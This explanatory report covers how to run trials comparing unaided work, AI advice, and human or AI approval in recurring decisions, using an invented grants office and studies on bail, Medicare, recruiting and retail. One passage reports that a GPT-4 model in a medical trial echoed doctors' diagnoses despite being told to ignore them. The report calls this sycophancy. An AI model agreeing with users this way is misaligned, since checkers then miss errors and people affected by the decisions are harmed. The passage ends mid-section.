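# Testing unaided work, AI advice and approval structures in recurring decisions

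## Three ways to divide a decision between people and AI

Many organisations make the same kind of decision thousands of times a year. A benefits agency grants or refuses claims, a court sets bail, a health insurer approves treatments, and a child-protection office chooses which reports to investigate. AI systems, which range from short scoring formulas to large language models, can now propose a decision based on the same file the official reads. The organisation then needs a decision structure, which is a rule that sets out who proposes a decision, who sees what, who checks and who makes the final decision on a case.

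Broadly, people can decide unaided, they can decide with advice from AI, or one party can propose a decision that the other must approve. Nobody can tell from first principles which of these works best in a given office, so researchers randomly assign cases or workers to each structure and compare the results. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine.

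### One application under each structure

In a hypothetical office, 60 caseworkers decide applications for hardship grants, which are small payments to people who cannot cover an urgent cost. One applicant asks for £400 to replace a broken cooker. The office's rules exclude anyone with more than £1,000 in savings, and her bank statement shows £1,300. But £900 of that belongs to her brother, who left it with her to pay for a funeral. She therefore qualifies, but finding this out takes a phone call.

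| Structure | Who proposes | Who checks | When the decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | A person, who sees no AI output | Nobody | When the person decides |
| Advice | The AI recommends | A person weighs the recommendation | When the person decides |
| Human approval | The AI | A person | Only if a person approves it, or unless a person overrides it |
| AI approval | A person | The AI | Once the AI clears it, or once a second person resolves the objection |
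| AI alone | The AI | Nobody | At once |

Without AI, the caseworker reads the statement and either phones the applicant and grants the money, or refuses without calling. With AI advice, she opens the file and finds a recommendation to refuse under the savings rule, but she must still decide herself. The recommendation might stop her from overlooking the rule, but it might also persuade her that she does not need to phone.

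Under human approval, the AI drafts a refusal and puts it in the caseworker's queue. In the strict version, nothing happens until she approves it. In the looser version, the refusal goes out on Friday unless she overrides it by deciding differently from the AI's proposal. Under AI approval, the caseworker decides first and proposes to grant the money. The AI objects because of the savings rule, so a second caseworker reads her note about the brother, and the grant stands. If the AI had not objected, the money would have gone out without a second person looking at the file.

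With AI alone, the refusal letter goes out within minutes. The office may never want to work this way, but AI alone belongs in the comparison as a benchmark. Without it, nobody can tell whether the people in the other structures make the AI's output better or worse.

"Approval" can mean that a person checks the AI's decisions or that the AI checks a person's, and "a human in the loop" describes both. Either way, mistakes that the checker misses get through. When the AI is the checker, each objection it raises also creates work for someone else.

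A current American pilot programme combines AI approval and human approval in a single process. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare (public health insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled), sets out the pilot's rules in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). In six states, a doctor who wants to give one of the listed treatments can ask for approval in advance. A private contractor reviews the request with AI tools and clinicians, and affirms coverage if the request meets Medicare's criteria. Before the contractor refuses a request, one of its clinicians must review it and confirm that it doesn't meet the criteria. For the doctor, this is close to AI approval, because a person proposes a treatment and the contractor, assisted by AI, clears the proposal or objects. The clinician who confirms a refusal, however, may be doing human approval of a decision that AI helped to make. CMS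 lists this human review among the programme's safeguards. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' objection that clinicians with heavy workloads will often defer to the AI.

### Why the AI's own accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually test an AI system by running it on a set of cases and counting how often it is right. Wang and Baiocchi point out that such a test measures only the system and cannot show what happens once a person uses it. People may ignore good output, which researchers call underreliance, or accept output they should have rejected, which is overreliance. The caseworker who approves the refusal of the cooker grant with little scrutiny is an example of overreliance.

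People often depart from AI output in practice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a scoring formula recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when the judge did not see it, and in about 25 percent when the judge did.

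Whether such departures help depends on which cases they fall on. For yes-or-no decisions the arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *c* the share of its right proposals that the person accepts, and *r* the share of its wrong proposals that the person rejects. Together they decide correctly in

*a · c* + (1 − *a*) · *r*

of all cases. This beats the AI alone, which scores *a*, only if (1 − *a*) · *r* is larger than *a* · (1 − *c*). In words, the person has to rescue more cases than she spoils. Suppose the AI in the invented grants office is right on 900 of 1,000 applications. A caseworker who wrongly overrides 5 percent of its right proposals spoils 45 cases, so she has to catch 45 of the 100 wrong ones merely to break even. If the AI is right on only 600, the same 5 percent costs 30 cases, and she breaks even by catching 30 out of 400. A better AI leaves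 its checker less room to add anything.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that also supports this, but instead holds the AI's accuracy at 73 percent while changing the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and people with the AI scored 69, which is worse than the AI by itself. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81 percent and people with an equally accurate AI scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. Whatever the explanation, the scores show that an organisation can learn very little about which structure to choose from the AI's accuracy alone.

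People may also have, or look for, information that the AI lacks, as with the brother's £900. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with child-protection workers who choose which reports to investigate. It found that access to an algorithm made workers better at scrutinising complementary information and cut hospital admissions for child injuries by 29 percent compared with people working on their own.

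### What the pooled experiments found

The fake-review and bird tasks belong to a much larger set. For their 2024 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They examined whether people and AI together did better than people alone, which they call augmentation, and whether the combination did better than the better of the two working alone, which they call synergy. They reported both comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples.

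Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). On average, combinations also did worse than the better of the two on tasks where people chose among fixed options, which are common in a grants office.

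These figures are dated, since most of the systems behind them were not generative AI. In a follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two on its own (*g* = −0.35). The second estimate rests on far less evidence, because only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the human checks on their work were small, so the estimates deserve some caution until outsiders have audited them.

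Based on these results, the invented grants office should probably expect AI advice to beat unaided work, and AI alone might beat advice if the AI is better at the task than the staff. But the average result is a poor predictor for any one office, because I² exceeds 90 percent in both meta-analyses. I² is the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling noise.

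The pooled evidence also includes few arrangements in which the AI checks the person, because in more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 set, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) examines a structure close to AI approval. A person and an AI judge the case independently; if they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This did better than AI advice in all 10 datasets examined, which ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting misinformation. Berger's explanation is that people given advice cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough. The result is a good reason to include AI approval in a trial, but a weaker reason to adopt it outright, because a comparison on datasets doesn't show how busy staff would handle the disagreements.

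### Why comparing offices misleads, and what chance repairs

Comparing offices that already use AI with offices that don't is not a reliable substitute for an experiment, because the offices may differ in other ways that affect their mistakes. Suppose the invented grants office adopts AI advice, a neighbouring office does not, and a year later the first office makes fewer mistakes. It may have adopted AI because it had an energetic manager and tidy digital files, either of which could reduce mistakes without AI. Or it may have adopted AI because it had a large backlog, in which case the comparison makes the AI look worse than it is. Statisticians can adjust for the differences they have measured, but not for unmeasured ones such as the manager's energy.

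The Medicare pilot has this problem on a large scale. According to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026), CMS said it chose the six states for "comparison feasibility", so they were not a random sample. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett then compared the change in those states with the change everywhere else. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15 percent from their earlier level and the other listed services by 19.5 percent. Comparing changes is better than comparing levels, but it still assumes that the six states would have followed the same trend as the rest without the pilot.

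The pilot changed three things at once. It added an approval step where traditional Medicare rarely had one, and it introduced AI. It also pays the contractors a share of the savings from denied claims, HPPR reports. Comparing states therefore cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the other two changes. Neprash said the study cannot yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

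Random assignment deals with the manager and the backlog. If something like a coin toss decides which applications come with AI advice, the two groups will resemble each other on average in everything else, including what nobody thought to record. A difference in results beyond what luck would produce then comes from the structure. (Chance does nothing about bundled changes. For those, the experimenter has to make sure that the conditions differ only in the structure under test.)

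In an experiment, an *arm* is one of the conditions being compared, so a trial in the grants office might have an unaided arm and an advice arm. The *unit of randomisation* is what researchers randomly assign to an arm, which could be a single application, a caseworker, a team or a whole site. The choice of unit matters because a caseworker may apply what she learned from the AI on one application to the next. The *outcome* is what researchers measure to judge the arms, such as the share of decisions that a review panel finds wrong. They often measure it in someone other than the person who receives the AI output. In Wang and Baiocchi's example, the physician sees the alert, and the outcome is whether the patient does better.

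*Blinding* means keeping people unaware of which arm a case is in, so that the knowledge cannot change their behaviour. In the Dane County trial, arrestees were not supposed to know whether the judge had seen a recommendation, so the recommendation could affect their conduct only through the judge's decision. This design allowed Ben-Michael and colleagues to compare the judge alone, the judge with the AI, and the AI alone, although the trial never put AI-only decisions into practice. Caseworkers in the grants office cannot be blind to advice on their own screens, but the applicants and the panel that reviews the decisions can be.

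### Why recurring work suits experiments

Differences between structures tend to be modest, so distinguishing them from chance variation takes many similar cases. Suppose 20 percent of decisions in the invented office are wrong under unaided work, and the office wants a good chance (80 percent, by convention) of detecting a fall to 17 percent. The standard formula gives about 2,600 applications in each arm. If each of the 60 caseworkers decides 15 a week, the office handles 900 a week and has enough for two arms in about six weeks. The formula treats every application as independent, so the number needed will be somewhat higher. Public agencies do reach this scale. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, evaluated a risk score on 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. It found that access to the score led to more services and foster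 placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment.

Recurring work also lets researchers study people who have had time to get used to the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave each participant about 30 cases in a single session and never told them whether they had been right. A caseworker in the invented office handles more than 30 applications in two weeks. Studies that did give feedback tended to report better performance by people and AI together, but the evidence is tentative and none of the studies varied feedback at random.

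Results have to arrive soon enough for staff to learn from them and for the office to act on them. A review panel can grade a sample of grant decisions within weeks, but it may take a year to find out whether a household later loses its home. By then the supplier may have replaced the AI the office tested. An office that has to wait that long for outcomes may still want a trial, but it will need an earlier measure it has reason to trust.

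Finally, the invented office will apply its choice repeatedly. At 900 applications a week, a structure that is right one percentage point more often prevents about 470 wrong decisions a year, which can justify considerable effort to identify it.

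## Turning each structure into a rule people can follow

AI advice can be arranged in many ways, and a trial tests only the arrangement its designers wrote down. Two medical trials show how much these arrangements can differ. In the first, doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions with an ordinary chatbot available, and did not score significantly better than doctors who used conventional sources such as medical databases. In the second, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and scoring scheme but instructed the chatbot to analyse each case itself, set its analysis beside the doctor's and comment on the differences. Doctors scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it gave a second opinion, against 75 percent with conventional sources alone. The AI alone did about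 equally well in both trials, with median scores of 92 and 89.5 percent.

Everett and colleagues credit the gain to the structured workflow. That is plausible, but doctors weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and experience with generative AI may explain part of the gain. In the first trial, 32 percent of the doctors had never used it, compared with 8 percent in the second. Either way, the word "advice" alone doesn't distinguish what the two trials tested.

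### What to write down for each arm

The invented grants office therefore needs more than the names of its structures. Each arm needs a written rule, complete enough that a caseworker who has never met the researchers could follow it. One possible set looks like this:

| What to fix | Unaided work | Advice | Human approval | AI approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges first | Caseworker | AI | AI | Caseworker |
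| What the other party sees | No other party | File, recommendation and reason | File, drafted decision and reason | File and caseworker's notes, but not her decision |
| If nobody acts | Application waits | Application waits | Application waits | Application waits |
| Who resolves disagreement | None arises | Caseworker | Caseworker | A second caseworker |
| Limit on overrides | None applies | No limit | No limit | First caseworker cannot override an objection |

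The AI-alone structure needs almost no rule. The office can run the AI silently on every application, including those in the unaided arm, and store what it would have decided.

Each row of the table reflects a choice that could have gone the other way. Under the advice structure, for example, the caseworker could see the AI's recommendation when she opens the file, as in the table, or only after recording her own decision. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, used the second order in a field experiment at an aluminium retailer. Salespeople set a price, saw the price suggested by a model of their own past pricing, and could then revise theirs. An office that wants to know how often advice changes minds needs this order, because the first one leaves no record of what the caseworker would have decided without the advice.

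The default matters most when staff are busy. If a drafted refusal goes out on Friday unless a caseworker overrides it, then in a week when half the staff are off sick, the AI is in effect deciding alone, even in an arm that is supposed to include human review. Making every application wait for a caseworker avoids this, but applicants then wait longer for a cooker.

Advice and human approval look almost identical in the table because in both, the AI goes first and the caseworker makes the final decision. They differ in how much work it takes to agree. Under advice, she starts from an empty decision form, so agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort. Under human approval, she gets a finished draft, which she can release with one click or replace by writing a new decision herself. If the office also requires a written reason for every override, disagreeing takes even more work. The designers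 have to decide whether that requirement is part of the approval structure. If it is, they should include it in the rule. If it isn't, caseworkers under advice should have to write reasons as well.

The rule should also specify what applicants are told about the AI's role, since their reaction may affect the result. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with a European savings bank, examines whether human involvement in an AI-based service benefits the customer. The rule should also name the version of the AI, because an update halfway through the test changes the arm.

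### What has to be equal across arms

The arms should differ only in their structure, but incentives can easily end up differing too. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied the records of a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that doesn't fit in a form. They added less when they were mentally tired, when they distrusted algorithms, and when their own interests diverged from the lender's. These are patterns in records, and their causes could be hard to separate, but they are reason enough to keep targets, pay and shift patterns the same in every arm. If the grants office gave its approvers a target of 40 files a day and its unaided caseworkers no target, it would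 be testing the effect of the target as well as the structure.

Time is harder to equalise, because saving time may be one of the benefits of a structure. The office could fix the number of applications per caseworker and let the minutes vary, in which case any benefit would show up as better decisions or spare time. Or it could fix the working hours and let the number of finished applications vary, in which case any benefit would show up as a shorter queue. Forcing every arm to spend exactly 20 minutes on each file would hide any time saved. The hours of the second caseworker who settles disagreements also have to count towards the AI-approval arm's total, because otherwise that arm would have more staff than the others.

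The office can't give identical training to people who will use an AI and people who won't, but it can give everyone the same number of hours and spend the unaided group's hours on the eligibility rules. If only the group with AI advice gets a reminder of a rule, the office may credit the AI with an improvement that a printed checklist would have achieved. In the cooker case, for example, the AI's recommendation reminds the caseworker that the savings rule exists, and a checklist might do that just as well.

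Even a careful experiment can vary two things at once. Everett and colleagues set out to vary whether the AI or the doctor went first, but the display also differed. Doctors who answered first saw the side-by-side comparison with the AI immediately, while those who saw the AI first could choose whether to open it. The small gap between the two arms therefore mixes the effects of order and display.

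The same trial suggests that complicated rules are harder to follow. Six of the 43 doctors in the second-opinion arm didn't follow the procedure on every case, for instance by pasting in the case description without their own answers. None of the 27 doctors in the other arm did this. Everett and colleagues kept all six in their randomly assigned arm, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. It measures the effect of telling people to follow a rule, even if some don't, which is the effect an office will get when it adopts the rule. A few days of rehearsal before the office's own trial will show which steps people skip.

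### When two approvals are better than one

An approval structure combines two fallible judgements, and how it combines them can be worked out on paper before a trial. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two extreme ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, any one decision-maker can approve it, so a project that one rejects gets another chance.

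Suppose the invented office receives 1,000 applications, of which 800 are eligible and 200 are not. A caseworker and the AI each accept 90 percent of the eligible applications and 20 percent of the ineligible ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to make a mistake on the files the caseworker gets wrong than on the others.

A caseworker alone grants 720 eligible applications (90 percent of 800) and 40 ineligible ones (20 percent of 200). If both must accept, the shares multiply, so the office grants 81 percent of the eligible applications (648) and 4 percent of the ineligible ones (8).

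| Rule for granting | Eligible, granted | Eligible, wrongly refused | Ineligible, wrongly granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | 720 | 80 | 40 |
| Both must accept | 648 | 152 | 8 |
| Both must accept, but the approver follows the AI unread in half the cases | 684 | 116 | 24 |
| Either may accept | 792 | 8 | 72 |
| A second caseworker settles disagreements | 778 | 22 | 21 |

The double check prevents 32 wrong grants and causes 72 more wrong refusals. Let *G* be the cost of a wrong grant and *R* the cost of a wrong refusal. The check pays only if

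32 · *G* > 72 · *R*, which means *G* > 2.25 · *R*.

An office should require both to accept only if it considers a wrong refusal less than half as bad as a wrong grant. That condition is hard to meet for hardship grants, because a wrong grant costs the office £400 and a wrong refusal leaves a household unable to cook.

The figure of 2.25 depends on the mix of applicants. It is 72 divided by 32, where 72 is the number of extra wrong refusals (800 eligible applications × 0.9 × 0.1) and 32 is the number of wrong grants avoided (200 ineligible applications × 0.2 × 0.8). If only 500 of the 1,000 applicants were eligible, these numbers would be 45 and 80, and double approval would be worthwhile once a wrong grant did 0.56 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Double approval therefore suits work where many proposals are bad, such as screening for fraud, far better than work where most applicants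 qualify.

"Either may accept" is the polyarchy. It beats the single caseworker if a wrong grant is less than 2.25 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which is the same threshold with the direction reversed. The Medicare pilot is closer to this rule, because a clinician must confirm a refusal but not an approval.

The row with the inattentive approver describes human approval under pressure. In half the cases the approver reads the file, and both she and the AI must accept. In the other half she releases whatever the AI drafted, so the AI decides. The result is halfway between the AI's own 720 correct and 40 wrong grants and the full double check's 648 and 8. Compared with the AI alone, there are 36 more wrong refusals and 16 fewer wrong grants, so the break-even ratio stays at 2.25. But the effect is half as large, and a trial needs roughly four times as many applications to detect it. Researchers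 who plan for a diligent approver and get a hurried one may therefore conclude that the check does nothing.

All of this assumes that one "no" is enough to stop a grant, but human approval often doesn't work like that. If the caseworker reads every file and may override the AI's refusals as well as its grants, her judgement settles every case, and the totals return to 720 and 40. On paper, human approval with unlimited overrides and a diligent approver is therefore the same as unaided work. Any difference in practice has to come from how the AI's draft affects her reading and judgement, and that effect can't be calculated.

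In the last row of the table, AI approval, the caseworker and the AI disagree on 208 of the 1,000 applications, and a second caseworker who is as good as the first decides those. Both kinds of error fall well below the level of one person working alone, which helps explain why Berger's version of the arrangement did better than advice on ten datasets. At 900 applications a week, the office would need about 187 second readings. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), also by Sah and Stiglitz, adds the cost of each further evaluation to the problem and examines how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require.

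The row is also optimistic, because disputed applications are likely to be the difficult ones. If the second caseworker did no better than chance on them, she would accept 72 of the 144 disputed eligible applications and 32 of the 64 disputed ineligible ones. The totals would again be 720 and 40, the same as for one caseworker alone. The structure's advantage therefore depends entirely on how well the second caseworker decides disputed applications, which an office could measure on past disputes before it commits to a trial.

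The other weak point is that the caseworker and the AI may not err independently. The bank statement showing £1,300 could mislead both. If they always erred on the same files, a second check would change nothing. The written rule can reduce shared errors by having each judge the file before seeing the other's answer, but both would still rely on the same evidence.

### Who may overrule the AI

Laws and policies often treat the right to override an algorithm as the safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argued that this right guarantees little, because both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. Two field experiments measured the effects of overriding in business, and both give this objection some support.

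The first took place at an American retailer of replacement car parts. Its algorithm flagged slow-selling products for removal from the shelves, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its proposals. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, in a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent.

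Products new to the market were an exception to the average, with overrides raising their profitability by more than 23 percent. Overrides did harm on established and declining products, which made up most of the range. Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation is that a new part has no sales history for the algorithm to learn from, while buyers hear from suppliers which parts are starting to sell.

This is a good design for a grants office to study because the retailer randomised whether an override took effect, which separates the effect of the authority to overrule from everything else the buyers did. The design works best when staff cannot tell which of their overrides will count, since people who know an override will be ignored may stop thinking about it. In this report's terms, the trial compared human approval with AI alone. It had no unaided arm, so it cannot show whether the algorithm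 improved on buyers who had never seen it, and no arm in which the algorithm checked the buyers.

The second experiment varied how much authority workers had to override an AI. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines and lets an AI decide how much to restock. The researchers assigned 553 workers to one of three rules: no overrides, free overrides, or at most two downward overrides (cuts to the AI's proposed quantity) per machine.

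| Rule | Stock, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95 percent lower | 1.19 percent lower |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | 1.28 percent lower | No harm found |

Unrestricted overrides reduced stock but also lost sales, and whether that is worthwhile depends on margins and storage costs. The limit kept about two thirds of the stock reduction without the lost sales. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to workers who were allowed only two overrides choosing the products where an override helped most. The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products on which workers had strong incentives, and, as at the parts retailer, for products in their growth stage. The growth-stage result appeared at two very different firms, which makes it more believable that people help mainly where they know something the AI has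 no data on.

As with the car parts, the trial had an AI-alone arm but no unaided arm and none with the AI as checker. The limit on overrides is also harder to apply elsewhere than it looks. Stocking one drink badly in a vending machine causes only a small loss. In the grants office, a quota of two overrides a day would mean refusing the third applicant who is holding her brother's money because the caseworker has no overrides left. A limit per case makes no sense there either, since each case has only one decision.

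A rule can also limit only the overrides that seem likely to do badly. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, draws on two experiments with over 700,000 products. The first experiment blocked overrides that had poor profit forecasts. A grants office could send doubtful overrides to a second caseworker instead of blocking them. But it would need another model to predict which overrides are doubtful, and that model would make errors too.

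### Who judges first, and what they see

The trial by Everett and colleagues is the one that randomised whether doctors saw the AI first. Seventy American doctors each worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The 3-point lead for seeing the AI first was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. Doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score closest to patient care, and this difference was statistically significant. It is reasonable to treat the question of order as still open, especially because the display also differed between the arms.

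The trial also lacked a separate unaided arm. The 75 percent for conventional sources comes from the answers that second-opinion doctors gave before they saw the AI's opinion, so their gain from 75 to 82 percent includes any improvement from looking at the case again. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent. Neither arm was an approval structure, because the doctor had the last word in both. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

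Everett and colleagues had told the AI to ignore the doctor's answers when it made its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output 3 percent of the time when the AI went first and 48 percent of the time when the doctor did. They link this difference to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. An AI that leans towards whatever it has just read will miss errors when it approves decisions, so the AI in the invented office is given the file but not the caseworker's decision.

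Her notes may still reveal her decision. The office could test how much this matters by running the AI on a few hundred past applications with and without the notes and counting how often its answer changes. The trial used a version of GPT-4, and enrolment ended in January 2025, so the size of the effect may be quite different with a current model.

What the human checker sees can matter as much as the order. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan evaluations with an algorithm that was already highly accurate. The experiment varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation, as Lu explains in an Arizona State University interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. Evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to disagree on, chiefly those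 where the factors seemed to contradict one another or didn't fit the case. As a result, they wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Frequent disagreement, however, made decisions worse.

Lu calls this "structured disagreement", though the contrast he describes is in the information people receive, not in a procedure for arguing with the AI. The study doesn't compare different orders in which the person and the AI judge, or different choices of who makes the final decision, so it can't show whether advice or approval works better. It does show that the instruction "the caseworker sees the recommendation" is incomplete, because people override recommendations differently when they also see the reasons. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, another lending study by Lu, includes a machine-only comparison and also found that information matters.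 Human involvement reduced the default rate when people had both extensive information and the machine's explanations.

### Whether the approver is paying attention

The calculation for double approval depended heavily on how many files the approver really reads. In the best-known experiment on this, now rather old, Dell'Acqua (2022, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*) hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each. He randomly gave them no AI, an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, or a benchmark that was almost always right. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and the analysis used the other 32.

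| AI assistance | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72 percent | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75 percent | 75 percent | 30 |
| Better AI | 85 percent | 74 percent | 19 |
| Benchmark | over 99 percent | 85 percent | 19 |

Dell'Acqua's interpretation is that people are tempted to stop making an effort when the AI is good, so a worse AI can lead to better decisions. In the paper's simple model, checking takes effort, and a rational person skips the check more often as the AI's signal becomes more precise. If the AI is good enough that people stop checking everything, but not so good that checking is unnecessary, they rely on it and share its mistakes.

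The evidence for the headline finding is weaker than its fame suggests. When decisions are scored simply as right or wrong, the difference between recruiters using the two imperfect AIs could easily be due to chance (*p* about 0.5). It approaches significance (*p* about 0.05) only on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiters were. The evidence on time spent is stronger, but recruiters with the better AI worked about as long as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI took ten seconds longer. The largest losses came from relying on the AI too little. Recruiters with the 85 percent accurate AI scored about ten points below it, and those with the near-perfect AI lost about 14 points by overruling it.

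The experiment had an unaided arm, and the AI's own accuracy serves as the AI-alone benchmark. It had no approval arm of either kind, since recruiters always made the decision themselves. It applies to approvers only by analogy, in that someone who has only to release a finished draft has even less reason to open the file. The grants office can check this easily if its software logs whether the approver opened the bank statement before releasing the decision. The office can then calculate the share of approvals made without opening the statement and use it in place of the assumed half.

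### Writing a rule for AI approval

None of the experiments described here tests AI approval. The second-opinion arm in Everett and colleagues' trial comes nearest, but the doctors could ignore what the AI wrote. An office that wants an AI approval arm has to write the rule without a tested example to copy.

The first step is to define what counts as an objection. The simplest rule is that the AI objects whenever its decision differs from the caseworker's. In the example of 1,000 applications, this produces 104 objections to grants and 104 to refusals. In each group, 72 of the applicants are eligible, so 72 of the objections to grants are false alarms, while 72 of the objections to refusals are correct. The AI is equally accurate on grants and refusals, but its objections to refusals are right more often because most applicants are eligible.

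The second caseworker will soon notice the false alarms and may start to dismiss all objections, including the good ones. The office could tell her how often each kind of objection has proved right. It could also let the AI object only to refusals, which halves the extra work and turns the structure into "either may accept", with a second caseworker to catch the AI's mistakes.

The rule must also specify what the second caseworker sees. If the file shows that a colleague wanted to grant the money and the AI objected, she may side with the colleague out of loyalty or with the AI out of caution. Showing her both positions and the reasons for them, without saying which came from whom, prevents both, provided that the writing style doesn't reveal which is the AI's.

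Finally, the office needs a rule for when she is too busy to look. If the first caseworker's decision takes effect after five days, then during a backlog AI approval has the same results as unaided work, only later. If the application waits indefinitely, eligible people go without money because of objections that are mostly wrong. The office might release disputed grants after five days but hold disputed refusals for a second reading, since the disputed grants are usually sound and the refusals usually aren't.

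## Measuring which structure decides better

The invented grants office has a written rule for every arm, but it still has to decide how to judge which arm does better. It could count how often caseworkers agree with the AI, ask experts to rate the decisions, follow what happens to applicants, or add up the time and money each arm uses. These measures can favor different arms, so the office should choose its main one before the trial starts.

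| Measure | In the invented office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | Share of decisions that match the AI's | Rises when caseworkers accept the AI's mistakes |
| Expert rating | A panel grades a sample of files without knowing the arm | The panel knows only what is in the file |
| Outcome for the affected party | Whether a household that got money was eligible, or whether a refused one later lost its home | Often missing, rare or slow to appear |
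| Cost or time | Minutes per application, including second readings, plus the price of the AI | Doesn't measure quality |

### Why agreement is not quality

Agreement between caseworkers and the AI doesn't measure whether the caseworkers improve the decisions, though it is the easiest measure to collect because the software already logs it. If every caseworker released every draft unread, agreement would be 100 percent and the decisions would be exactly as good as the AI's alone.

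A recommendation can also change decisions without making them better informed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge may feel safer releasing someone if she can point to a recommendation afterwards.

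Agreement is still worth recording because it helps to explain the other results. If advice makes no difference to quality, agreement rates can help the office tell whether the AI was unhelpful or the caseworkers ignored it. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found none that reported how often clinicians agreed with, overrode or relied on the AI.

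Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, has a tool called AI Consult that uses the language model GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda counted the visits that ended with a red signal unresolved. Doctors who knew nothing about the tool then rated a sample of visits. They found diagnostic errors in 46 percent of visits that ended on red for diagnosis, 35 percent of those that ended on yellow and 21 percent of those that ended on green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was around 30 percent under every colour. Agreement with this AI was therefore a reasonable stand-in for quality in diagnosis but not in the choice of tests, and Penda needed the doctors' ratings to find that out.

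### What a panel can judge from the file

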